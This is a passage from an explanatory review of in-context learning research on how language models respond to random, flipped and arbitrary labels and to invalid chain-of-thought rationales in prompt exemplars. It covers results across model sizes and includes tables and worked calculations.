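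TREC and financial_phrasebank provide better evidence that the pairing matters. GPT-NeoX dropped 31 points on TREC and 23 on the financial news when the labels were shuffled, although their proportions stayed the same. Over all seventeen datasets, shuffled labels lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and uniform random labels lowered it by 15.7. Macro-F1 fell by 6.9 and 8.4 points, respectively. Much of the disagreement with the original study therefore comes from combining accuracy with uniform random labels. Breaking the pairing alone lowered either measure by about 7 points, which is more than the original study's average but far less than the hate-speech figure.

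These averages are rough because the scores varied widely between draws. On SST-2, for instance, GPT-NeoX scored 84.9% with random labels, about half of which are correct, but 70.8% when exactly half were correct.

Min and colleagues had also found that exemplars with only wrong labels still beat no exemplars, but in the GPT-NeoX averages, exemplars with only wrong labels did 9 points worse than none. Uniform random labels kept about 20% of the gain in accuracy, and shuffled labels kept about 63%.

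On SST-2, whose two labels are about equally common, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 90.3% with gold labels to 49.4% when all labels were wrong. Its macro-F1 with the wrong labels was 33.7, close to the 33.3 that a constant answer gives on a balanced two-way task. So GPT-J apparently stopped distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones. It did not adopt the reversed rule or fall back on its prior.

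### When low sensitivity means failure

GPT-NeoX's accuracy on medical_questions_pairs, a test of whether two medical questions mean the same, stays between 49% and 52% in every column of the table. The sensitivity is almost zero because the model cannot do the task, so wrong labels can't lower its accuracy much. Yoo and colleagues found that this pattern was general when they compared each dataset's sensitivity with the margin by which gold-labeled exemplars beat random guessing. Where sensitivity was below 0.1, the models struggled to classify in any useful way. Including such datasets in an average makes models look robust to wrong labels.

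Yoo and colleagues therefore limited their search for conditions that reduce sensitivity to eight datasets on which the models did well. Channel scoring reduced sensitivity on average, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. They suspect that a model relies more on its prior and less on the prompt when it has to produce a whole sentence instead of one label. The "N/A" correction of Zhao and colleagues also lowered sensitivity and generally raised accuracy, most clearly in GPT-NeoX.

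A more detailed template had a similar effect. The minimal template only marks the layout, while the verbose one adds the question "Is the following review positive or negative?" before each review. The verbose template lowered sensitivity and GLER without reducing accuracy. This makes sense if a model uses the exemplars partly to identify the task, since it would rely on them less for that when the prompt states the task. Increasing the number of exemplars from one to sixteen raised sensitivity, GLER and gold-label accuracy.

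The effect of model size is harder to interpret. Yoo and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 175 billion weights and found that larger models tended to be more sensitive to whether labels were correct. They had expected the opposite, because larger models have more prior knowledge. Sensitivity levelled off at around 6 billion weights, while accuracy with gold labels kept improving. The levelling-off is uncertain because they used only six datasets for this comparison and ran GPT-3 just once.

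### Probabilities at every prompt length

Accuracy records only which label comes out on top. Suppose that one model gives the correct label for a complaint a probability of 95% and another gives it 55%. Both are right, but the second is close to tossing a coin. To catch such differences, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment with two further measures:

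log likelihood = average of log P(correct label)

entropy = −Σ P(*y*) log P(*y*), summed over the allowed labels

In the example, the first model has a log likelihood of −0.05 and an entropy of 0.20, and the second has a log likelihood of −0.60 and an entropy of 0.69. A higher log likelihood is better. Entropy measures only how evenly a model spreads its probability, and its maximum for two labels is 0.69.

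Kossen and colleagues also measured performance at every number of exemplars that fits into a prompt, up to 140 on SST-2 for the LLaMa-2 models. A single pass over a long prompt replaces the separate runs this would normally need, because a language model predicts the token at each position from the text before it. Its prediction at the tenth label, for example, is based on nine exemplars.

They tested ten models with 7 to 70 billion weights on nine tasks and averaged the results over 500 sets of exemplars. They drew the random labels from the tasks' training data, so common labels stayed common. This largely avoided the shift in proportions that complicated the hate-speech result. The table shows how much log likelihood the models lost at the longest prompt length when random labels replaced the correct ones.

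| Model | SST-2 | Financial news | Hate speech | News topics | Medical questions | Entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LLaMa-2 70B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

A loss of 0.51 means the correct label's typical probability (the geometric mean) was about 1.7 times as high when the exemplars had correct labels as when they had random ones. The near-zero values on the right mostly come from smaller models that did little or no better than guessing on those tasks even with correct labels, the pattern Yoo and colleagues had described. Where models beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always caused a statistically significant loss. LLaMa-2 70B's log likelihood fell on all nine tasks.

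The new measures helped most with the weaker models. On SST-2, random labels lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B by only 3.6 points but raised its entropy by 0.21. Accuracy on the same task fell much further for the larger LLaMa models, by 34.8 points for LLaMa-2 70B and 47.4 for LLaMa 65B. The entropy of LLaMa-2 70B also rose by 0.56, which is most of the difference between certainty and an even split between the two labels.

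It is reasonable for a model to become less certain when the labels in a prompt have nothing to do with the reviews, but to do so it must use the pairing of reviews and labels. Kossen and colleagues suggest that capable models might even recognise that the answers in a prompt are random and imitate the randomness.

Randomising only some of the labels for LLaMa-2 70B on SST-2 lowered log likelihood as soon as 20% were random. Accuracy held fairly steady until the share reached 60%, when roughly 70% of the labels were still correct because about half of the random ones were right by chance. A few labelling mistakes may therefore lower a model's confidence without changing its answers.

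With small Falcon models, random labels sometimes gave a better log likelihood than no exemplars. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to task recognition, as Pan and colleagues would. Correct labels still did significantly better in those cases.

### Telling two authors apart

Tests with random labels can show that a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, but on a familiar task the model might use it only to decide how far to trust a rule it already has. To test whether models can learn a new rule, Kossen and colleagues made a dataset from private messages between two of the paper's authors, where the task was to identify who wrote each message. They took the last 151 messages, removed 42 that were only links, meeting notes or similar, and truncated the rest to at most 200 characters. This left 58 messages by one author and 51 by the other, many as plain as "No problem!"

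A model may have learned in pretraining what it means to identify an author, but it cannot have learned these two people's private habits that way. Every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B did better than guessing, and larger LLaMa-2 models did better than smaller ones. This is the kind of task learning that Min and colleagues had thought absent.

Some messages contain a name, which gives the models a possible shortcut. They could guess that a message greeting Anna is not by Anna without knowing anything about either writer. Kossen and colleagues mention such greetings as a possible reason the larger models slightly preferred the true names to swapped ones. But accuracy was very similar when they swapped the names or replaced them with arbitrary labels, so the greetings can't explain much of the result.

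### Why the original experiment found so little

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons for the small effects in the original study. The study did not use probability-based measures. It used sixteen exemplars, and the damage from random labels grows as the prompt gets longer. Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. Its models may also have performed close to chance on some tasks.

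The missing probabilities explain why someone could overlook the effect in a small Falcon model, but not the accuracy losses of 20 to 47 points that several LLaMa models showed on SST-2. When Min and colleagues varied the number of exemplars in one test, the gap between gold and random labels did not widen. They used smaller models, however, so prompt length may matter mainly for models that can make use of many exemplars. The results of Yoo and colleagues point to channel scoring as another explanation, since it makes models less sensitive to labels and half of the original comparisons used it.

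### Similar exemplars and newer models

How a researcher chooses the exemplars also affects how much their labels matter. The experiments so far used random exemplars, but many practical systems look up the solved examples that most resemble the query. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, with exemplars chosen this way, random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all the datasets tested.

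The political-text experiments in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suggest why. In one, Mistral-7B sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. Adding the twenty most similar solved examples to a prompt with written category definitions raised its weighted F1, an average that gives common categories more weight, from 0.548 to 0.774. The researchers then took the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using the language model. On this task and one other where retrieval helped substantially, that vote recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement.

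When most of the examples similar to a query share its correct label, a model can do well by repeating that label, so wrong labels mislead it. Mishra and colleagues confirmed this by swapping two labels, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", while keeping the retrieved texts and their order fixed. The model's answers moved towards the swapped labels. Written definitions weakened this effect but did not remove it. A model that responds strongly to labels may therefore only be copying from the nearest examples rather than inferring a general rule.

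Performance can also depend on which labels are wrong, not just how many. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained Llama models on long prompts with either model-generated labels or gold labels corrupted at random to the same accuracy. The model-generated labels did substantially better in every comparison. The researchers suspect that these labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task, so their errors may conflict less with its prior.

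Results for other kinds of models are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers models that don't use the usual transformer design. Two of them, with a little over a billion weights each, gained only marginally from gold-labeled exemplars but did much worse when every label was wrong. However, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) supports the original view for two models that take audio as input, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. They still answered in the right form when the labels were shuffled among the audio clips, and the researchers conclude that these models mostly use exemplars to pick up the label space and the output format.

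Correct labels do not guarantee useful exemplars either. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited film reviews to change their sentiment, for example by turning "I can say" into "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. Prompts with these reviews lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews in every model family tested, sometimes below the zero-shot score.

### What remains of "labels barely matter"

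The claim still fits the conditions it came from: a handful of randomly chosen exemplars, mostly small models, channel scoring and a task the model already knows. Exemplars can also remain useful when their inputs and labels are mispaired. GPT-NeoX kept 63% of the gain with shuffled labels. But the re-tests contradict the stronger claim that models don't use the pairing, and the author-identification task contradicts the claim that they can't learn a new rule from it.

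The practical advice in the original study now looks risky. A user who attached arbitrary labels to unlabeled inputs would have lost 25 points on TREC with GPT-NeoX, compared with a correctly labeled prompt. Anyone who must guess the labels should at least keep them in realistic proportions and state the task in the prompt. A few correct labels are usually easy to get, and on a task the model does not already know, they may be its only way to learn the rule.

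## Reversed and meaningless labels, and the effect of model size

Random labels contain no rule, so a low score with them could mean either that a model followed its exemplars or that the exemplars disrupted its predictions. Flipped labels follow a rule that contradicts the pretrained prior. Meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" remove the prior's usual answer, because nothing in pretraining connects a complaint with "Foo". In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues used flipped and meaningless labels to study how the balance between prior and exemplars changes with model size.

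The seven classification tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), telling subjective from objective sentences (SUBJ), detecting hate speech and recognising entailment (RTE). The models came from five families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Each prompt had 16 exemplars per class, so a two-way task had 32, twice as many as in the original random-label experiment. Each dataset had only 100 queries, so a difference of a few percentage points on one dataset could easily be due to chance.

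### Following a reversed rule

In the flipped-label test, the researchers raised the share of flipped labels from 0% to 100% and still graded the answers against gold labels.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a balanced two-way task with gold-labeled exemplars. The exemplar labels are then flipped, but its answers are still scored against the gold labels. If the model ignores the flipped labels and relies on its prior, it stays near 80%. If it answers at random or gives every query the same answer, it scores about 50%. To score 20%, it must distinguish the two classes as well as before and give the opposite label. Guessing cannot produce such a low score, so a result far below 50% shows that the model followed the exemplars.

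The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with gold labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. A perfect reversal would have given 9.7%, so the model went about 84% of the way. Small models lost only a little accuracy and often stayed above 50%. (Models sometimes wrote an answer outside the label space, which also lowers the score, but this happened mostly with small models and probably explains little of the 22.5%.)

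SUBJ was an exception. Accuracy fell in every model family, even for the smallest models, and Jerry Wei and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps the models have a weaker prior for this task, because ordinary text often puts "positive" near praise but rarely labels a sentence "subjective".

### "Foo" and "Bar"

In the other test, the exemplars used "Foo" for "negative" and "Bar" for "positive". An answer counted as correct if it was the symbol for the gold label. Here a score *above* chance shows that the model used the pairing of inputs with labels.

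Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when arbitrary symbols replaced the usual labels. On RTE, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored close to chance, while the one with 540 billion did far better. On both RTE and hate speech, the two smaller Codex models scored at chance and the largest scored above 80%. The model size needed depends on the task, since even small models scored above chance with few exemplars on easier tasks, including SST-2 and SUBJ.

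The largest Codex model, code-davinci-002, did about as well with numbers, letters or names of fruit as with natural labels. But when the researchers removed the inputs' meaning by replacing every word with another from the same prompt, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. The models apparently learned new labels for a distinction they could already make, rather than the distinction itself.

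Changing the words around the exemplars from "Input" and "Output" to "Review" and "Sentiment" made the smallest Codex model do worse with arbitrary labels on all three datasets tested, but hardly affected the largest. Jerry Wei and colleagues suggest that task-related words lead a small model to rely on its prior knowledge instead of the exemplars' input-label pairings.

Almost every model did worse with flipped labels than with arbitrary ones. The gap was widest for medium-sized models, reaching 74 points on SST-2 for the InstructGPT model text-curie-001. This model could learn to label a negative review "Foo" but did not learn to label it "positive", so its difficulty with flipped labels must have come from the usual meaning of the label words.

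### Is size the cause?

Size alone does not explain the GPT-3 results. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, yet flipped labels only reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. On many tasks, arbitrary labels also reduced its accuracy more than that of smaller GPT-3 models. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore classify every GPT-3 model as "small". This makes their claim partly circular, because a model's response to flipped labels then helps determine whether it counts as large.

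Part of this result may simply reflect that a model cannot reverse a distinction it does not make. On RTE and on a task of spotting duplicate questions, the largest GPT-3 model was at chance even with gold labels, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models exceeded 80%.

Models from different families also differ in training as well as size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed their order by size. The three PaLM models are easier to compare because they had the same training data and procedure and differed only in size. The larger PaLM models responded more to flipped labels, with accuracy as low as 31% when all labels were flipped. This is the paper's best evidence that size itself matters, although it comes from only three models.

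A test with lists of random integers suggests that size alone does not enable a model to learn a rule from exemplars. Each list's label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of its integers exceeded a threshold. With 16 integers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. All three PaLM models could do the task with up to eight integers per list, with little difference between them. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that something other than the number of weights must explain the Codex result. The form of the exemplars can also matter. A later section covers a model with only 8 billion weights that flips its answers when the exemplars include rationales.

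### What instruction tuning strengthens

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so comparing the two shows what that training changes. With arbitrary labels, the 8-billion-weight Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched the 62-billion-weight PaLM. But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance on average, even when every label was flipped.

Instruction tuning seems to have improved the model's use of exemplars and also strengthened its prior about what label words mean. The training prompts contain exemplars and use label words in their normal sense, so both the exemplars and the prior help the model predict the right answer. With labels like "Foo" and "Bar", only the exemplars help. With flipped labels, the exemplars conflict with the prior, and the prior had more influence in Flan-PaLM.

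This may not be true of all instruction tuning. The model with the most striking reversal, text-davinci-002, belongs to InstructGPT, a family that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 to isolate the effect of that training, because they could not tell whether the two families started from the same pretrained models.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to restore the lost flexibility. They argue that a model can ignore the exemplars in ordinary instruction tuning, because the instruction and the label words already reveal the task. They therefore trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and each label replaced by one of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and unrelated words. The model then had to use the pairings to work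 out which symbol came next. (MetaICL's training, described earlier, kept the datasets' own labels and so left this shortcut open.)

The researchers tested the models on eleven new datasets, with four exemplars per class and symbols not used in the tuning. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Usual labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
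|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The smallest model became worse with the usual labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues suspect that the tuning overrode some of its prior knowledge.

The flipped-label test reversed the labels of both the exemplars and the queries, so a high score means that a model followed the reversed rule. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-weight model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion, although the tuning data contained no flipped labels. This brought the models back to about the level of the original PaLM models, or above it.

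With reversed labels, the models scored far below chance before symbol tuning and, on average, at chance or slightly above afterwards. On a few datasets, including SUBJ, the symbol-tuned models followed the reversed rule much better than guessing. Symbol tuning mostly reduced the influence of the labels' usual meanings, and it did not make the models reliable at reversing them.

### Task recognition and task learning at different sizes

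Pan and colleagues used three kinds of label to measure task recognition and task learning separately. Random labels keep the label words but break their pairing with the inputs, so they are meant to measure recognition. Abstract labels, such as numbers, keep the pairing but remove the meaning, so they are meant to measure learning. Gold labels allow both. Even abstract labels can carry a bias (the models associated "0" with "negative"), so the researchers randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for each prompt. They also removed any wording that described the task.

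They ran these prompts on sixteen datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of exemplars. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points when given eight exemplars.

With abstract labels, small models improved little however many exemplars they received. Larger models improved steeply, and with 32 exemplars the largest scored well above their results with random labels. OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 model matched their gold-label scores with only 16 exemplars. LLaMA-65B also improved with more exemplars but did not match its gold-label score. Gains were smaller on harder tasks like natural language inference.

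These results suggest that small models mostly recognise tasks and that larger ones can also learn new pairings. But the random-label score probably doesn't measure recognition alone. As the previous section described, random labels harm larger models more, because those models respond to the pairings. A larger model could recognise the task better but also lose more to the bad labels, and so score about the same as a smaller one.

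The GPT-3 results also seem to conflict with those of Jerry Wei and colleagues, who found that its largest model did poorly with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams used different datasets and templates, and matching a gold-label score means less if that score is low. Pan and colleagues warn that models might perform "task learning" by connecting the patterns in a prompt to concepts from pretraining, which would make it an advanced kind of recognition.

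Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities while models were still in training. They tested saved versions of several models, from 410 million to 12 billion weights, on the same sixteen datasets. They counted two successive versions as showing competition when accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels moved in opposite directions, each by more than one point. The intensity was the loss in one ability divided by the gain in the other:

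intensity = |change in the ability that fell| / |change in the ability that rose|

All the models showed some competition, and in some it occurred in more than half the intervals. Models whose competition was more intense on average tended to do worse on gold-labeled prompts at the end of training (correlation −0.591). In the Pythia series, whose six models differ in size but not in training set-up, larger models showed competition earlier but less intensely, with one exception. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model has the capacity to develop the two abilities separately.

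"Competition" may be too strong a word, because two scores that fluctuate independently also move in opposite directions about half the time, and a correlation across a small group of models cannot show that one ability suppresses the other. Combining two saved versions, one best at recognition and the other best at learning, did improve results. Two small models combined this way could beat a single model with more than twice their total weights, so the final version of a model does not necessarily have the best of both abilities.

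### The limits of overriding a prior

Kossen and colleagues agree that models can learn from flipped labels but dispute that they can fully override their priors. They flipped the labels in prompts of every length that fit in the context window and measured how well the models predicted the flipped labels. Accuracy rose well above chance, but the predictions levelled off at a lower certainty than with gold labels.

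On SST-2, entropy at the longest prompt length was higher with flipped labels than with gold ones, but the gap shrank with model size, from 0.52 for LLaMa-2 7B to 0.48 for 13B and 0.17 for 70B. On news topics, a four-way task where entropy can reach 1.39, the gap grew with size, from 0.75 to 0.95 to 1.00. On SUBJ, where even small models had followed flipped labels, the gap was at most 0.10 for these three models, which fits the idea that their prior on that task is weak.

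The models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones. It made little difference whether "A" stood for negative and "B" for positive or the other way round. Telling a model in the prompt that the labels were flipped improved its predictions at first but eventually stopped helping.

The models also weighted exemplars differently depending on their position. Kossen and colleagues built prompts in which half the exemplars had gold labels and half had flipped ones. Some prompts began with the gold labels, some began with the flipped ones, and some alternated. The models tended to follow whichever rule came last in the prompt, whereas a learner that weighted every exemplar equally would make the same predictions in all three cases.

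This differs from the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found, in which a model prefers the *label* that appears near the end. Here both labels could appear near the end, and the models favoured the more recent way of *pairing* inputs with labels. Kossen and colleagues point out that instructions and exemplars meant to control a model's behaviour may therefore lose influence when later user input contradicts them.

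### How both findings could be right

Jerry Wei and colleagues count answers, while Kossen and colleagues also look at probabilities. Suppose, as a simplification, that the prior and the exemplars each contribute to the log-odds of a label (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other label):

log-odds of the exemplars' label = evidence from the exemplars ± evidence from the prior

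The sign is plus when the exemplars agree with the prior and minus when they contradict it. If a prior contributes 3 and a set of exemplars contributes 4, gold labels give 3 + 4 = 7, or a probability of 99.9% for the correct label. Flipped labels give 4 − 3 = 1, or 73% for the reversed label. The model gives the reversed answer, so the override looks complete when measured by accuracy, but the model's lower certainty shows that the prior still has an effect. The InstructGPT result is consistent with this reading, since text-davinci-002 scored 22.5% rather than 9.7%.

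This does not yet explain the plateau, because evidence from consistent exemplars should keep adding up until the prior hardly matters. The preference for recent exemplars might explain it. If each exemplar counted 10% less than the one after it, even an unlimited number of them would contribute no more than ten at full weight:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

A strong prior would then keep some influence no matter how long the prompt became. Kossen and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the models' actual weighting may be quite different.

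Their disagreement about small models is harder to settle. Kossen and colleagues say their results do not support the claim that small models keep their predictions when labels are flipped. They used different models and tested prompts with as many exemplars as would fit, while Jerry Wei and colleagues used 16 per class. A model's probabilities can also shift towards the reversed labels before its answers change. It seems safer to treat override as a matter of degree that depends on the strength of the prior, the number of exemplars and the model's training, as well as its size.

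### A theory of why larger models respond more to labels

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a very simple model. It has a single, simplified (linear) attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. The model is trained on many tasks, each with its own hidden weights **w**. Each input is a list of numbers **x**, and its correct label is the weighted sum *y* = **w** · **x**. For each task, the model is given *N* solved exemplars and must predict the label of a query.

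The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances along these directions, which Shi and colleagues treat as hidden features. They represent the size of the model by a number *r*, the rank of its attention weights, which limits how many directions the model can use. Its prediction then has the form

prediction = Σ *vᵢ aᵢ qᵢ*, summed over *i* = 1, …, *d*

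where *qᵢ* is the part of the query that lies along direction *i*, and *aᵢ* measures how strongly the exemplars' labels rise and fall with that direction. Shi and colleagues prove that the best possible model of size *r* uses

*vᵢ* = *N* / ((*N* + 1)λᵢ + λ₁ + … + λ_d) for *i* ≤ *r*, and *vᵢ* = 0 for *i* > *r*

A small model thus keeps only the *r* directions with the most variance, because using them reduces its average error the most. A larger model uses these directions in the same way and adds less important ones.

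Now suppose that a prompt has *M* exemplars whose labels contain random errors with variance σ². The errors affect every *aᵢ*, but the model only picks them up along the directions it uses. Working this through the formula, the errors add

(σ² / *M*) · Σ *vᵢ*² λᵢ², summed over *i* = 1, …, *r*

to the expected squared error of the prediction. Each further direction adds another positive term. With clean labels, the extra directions help a larger model predict more accurately. If the labels are noisy enough, the damage outweighs this benefit and the smaller model does better.

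Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a two-layer model that must classify inputs by whether certain features add up to an odd or even number. They measure the model's size by its number of attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within a layer. They also report that experiments with Llama models on five language tasks agree with the theory.

The linear version explains why random errors could harm larger models more, but not the results with fully flipped labels. In the linear version, flipping every label changes *y* to −*y*, which reverses the prediction of a model of any size. Training also favors neither **w** nor −**w**, so the model has no prior for the flipped labels to contradict. A small language model that keeps calling complaints "negative" despite flipped labels does have such a prior.

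Some evidence also runs against Shi and colleagues' prediction that small models withstand noise in the inputs better than large ones. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced a growing share of the input words in prompts with arbitrary labels, small models generally fell to guessing once 25% to 50% of the words were replaced, and large ones only at 75% to 100%. This doesn't refute the theory, which deals with a different kind of noise, but it does limit how far one can apply the theory to real language models.

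### Newer models and images that contradict expectations

The flipped-label experiments above used models from 2023 or earlier. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related conflict in newer models that take both images and text. Such a model may answer "2" when asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock, because peacocks normally have two. The researchers collected ordinary and altered images for five tasks: counting legs, naming colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, and judging the direction and relative position of objects. They gave the exemplars correct answers and, where possible, balanced each set across the possible answers and between ordinary and altered images.

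With 16 exemplars, the Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion weights gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If exemplars only taught the answer format, they should help equally with both kinds of image. The gains at 4 and 8 billion were smaller and less concentrated on altered images, and shuffling the labels made little difference to small models. Wang and colleagues conclude that small models use exemplars more to learn the answer format than to override a prior.

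The researchers also tested five model families at around 30 billion weights, using ordinary and altered images together. All five improved with 16 exemplars, by 9.7 to 30.3 points. Size did not help equally on every task. In leg counting, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3-VL gained slightly more on altered images (32.6 points) than the 235-billion-weight version (29.4), and both lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary images.

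This conflict is easier to resolve than one with flipped labels. An exemplar that pairs a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5" contradicts the model's prior about dogs, but it matches the picture and uses "5" in its normal sense. The exemplars show that the task is to report what is visible, which the model may already be able to do. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is closer to task recognition than to task learning, even though the answer goes against the prior.

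The researchers also tested an ability that is weak in these models, asking them to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, with no misleading animals. Exemplars improved scores for some counts but not others, and lowered them for 10 and 15 shapes.

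## Worked solutions with invalid reasoning

Unlike a label, a rationale can reach the right answer by invalid steps. If a model learns how to reason from its exemplars, illogical solutions should make its own reasoning worse, and might even do more harm than leaving the rationales out.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this on two sets of questions in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They used 800 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, which are at about school level, and Bamboogle, which contains 125 factual questions that require combining several facts. Their main model was text-davinci-002, the InstructGPT model that mostly followed the flipped labels in Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiment.

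### Two solutions to the same problem

In one of the eight arithmetic exemplars, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35, and the question is how many remain.

| Part of the solution | Valid rationale | Invalid rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the question | Leah has 32, her sister 42 | Leah has 32, her sister 42 |
| First calculation | 32 + 42 = 74, the total | 42 − 32 = 10, the sister's surplus |
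| Next calculation | 74 − 35 = 39, what remains | 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

The sister's surplus doesn't help answer the question, and the 6 appears nowhere in the problem. One of the four factual exemplars asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a seventeenth-century king. The valid rationale goes from Dambar Shah to his son, then to his grandson. The invalid one goes from the king to his kingdom, then to its founder, then to a child of the founder who happens to have the right name.

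Wang and colleagues rewrote every exemplar by hand in this way, keeping the opening facts and replacing nearly everything after them. The equations in the invalid arithmetic solutions are all true, so the errors lie in which quantities are calculated and how the results are interpreted. Seven of the eight arithmetic exemplars and two of the four factual ones still end with the correct answer.

With exemplars that contained only questions and answers, text-davinci-002 solved 15.4% of the GSM8K problems. Valid rationales raised this to 48.5%, and invalid ones to 39.5%. Wang and colleagues report that invalid reasoning keeps over 80% of the performance, because 39.5/48.5 is 81%. Measured from the 15.4% baseline, the share of the gain kept is lower:

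(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 24.1 / 33.1 = 73%

On Bamboogle, the model's F1 score, which measures how well its answers match the correct ones, was 20.6 without rationales, 45.2 with valid ones and 39.4 with invalid ones. The score with invalid rationales was 87% of the score with valid ones, but the gain over no rationales was 76% as large (18.8 points versus 24.6). On both datasets, invalid rationales gave the model about three quarters of the benefit of valid ones.

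The lower accuracy with invalid exemplars is unlikely to be chance, at least on GSM8K. Of the 800 problems, the model solved 134 only with the valid exemplars and 62 only with the invalid ones. If validity made no difference, each of these counts should have been about 98, give or take 7, and the actual counts are far outside that range. Wang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that any systematic difference exists. They take the 62 as a sign that the validity of the exemplars has no strong connection with the quality of the answers.

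The evidence is stronger about the kind of reasoning the model produced. Its solutions after eight invalid exemplars looked just like its solutions after valid ones. The steps leading to a correct answer were almost always sound, and wrong answers had similar causes. In 20 problems that the model solved only with the valid prompt and 20 that it solved only with the invalid prompt, the most common error was misunderstanding the text, followed by leaving out a step and then by miscalculating. The drop in accuracy was also about the same for short and long problems.

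### What the model does copy

Since logic accounted for only part of the benefit, Wang and colleagues looked for other useful properties that the invalid rationales had kept. They divided a rationale into two components. *Bridging objects* are the intermediate items a solver needs to reach the answer. In arithmetic these are numbers and equations, and in factual questions they are the names of people or things. *Language templates* are the words around these objects, such as "in total they had".

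Each component has *relevance* if it comes from the question, so that the numbers are the question's own and the words are about Leah and her chocolates. It has *coherence* if the steps are in a workable order, with no step depending on a later one. The invalid Leah solution has both, because it uses 32, 42 and 35 and each sentence follows on from the one before.

To remove these properties, the researchers altered the valid rationales. For irrelevant objects, they replaced the question's numbers with random ones and recalculated, so that Leah and her sister start with 19 and 31 chocolates and finish with 21. For irrelevant language, they kept Leah's numbers but used them in a story about Patricia, who wants to donate some of her hair. For incoherence, they shuffled the numbers, the wording or both. The table gives four models' accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

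| Exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid rationale | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent objects | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Incoherent language | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Irrelevant objects | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Irrelevant language | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
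| No coherence at all | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| No relevance at all | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Each of these changes hurt text-davinci-002 more than invalid reasoning did. The model kept only 23% of the gain when neither component was coherent, and it scored 11.0% when neither was relevant, which is worse than it scored with no rationales.

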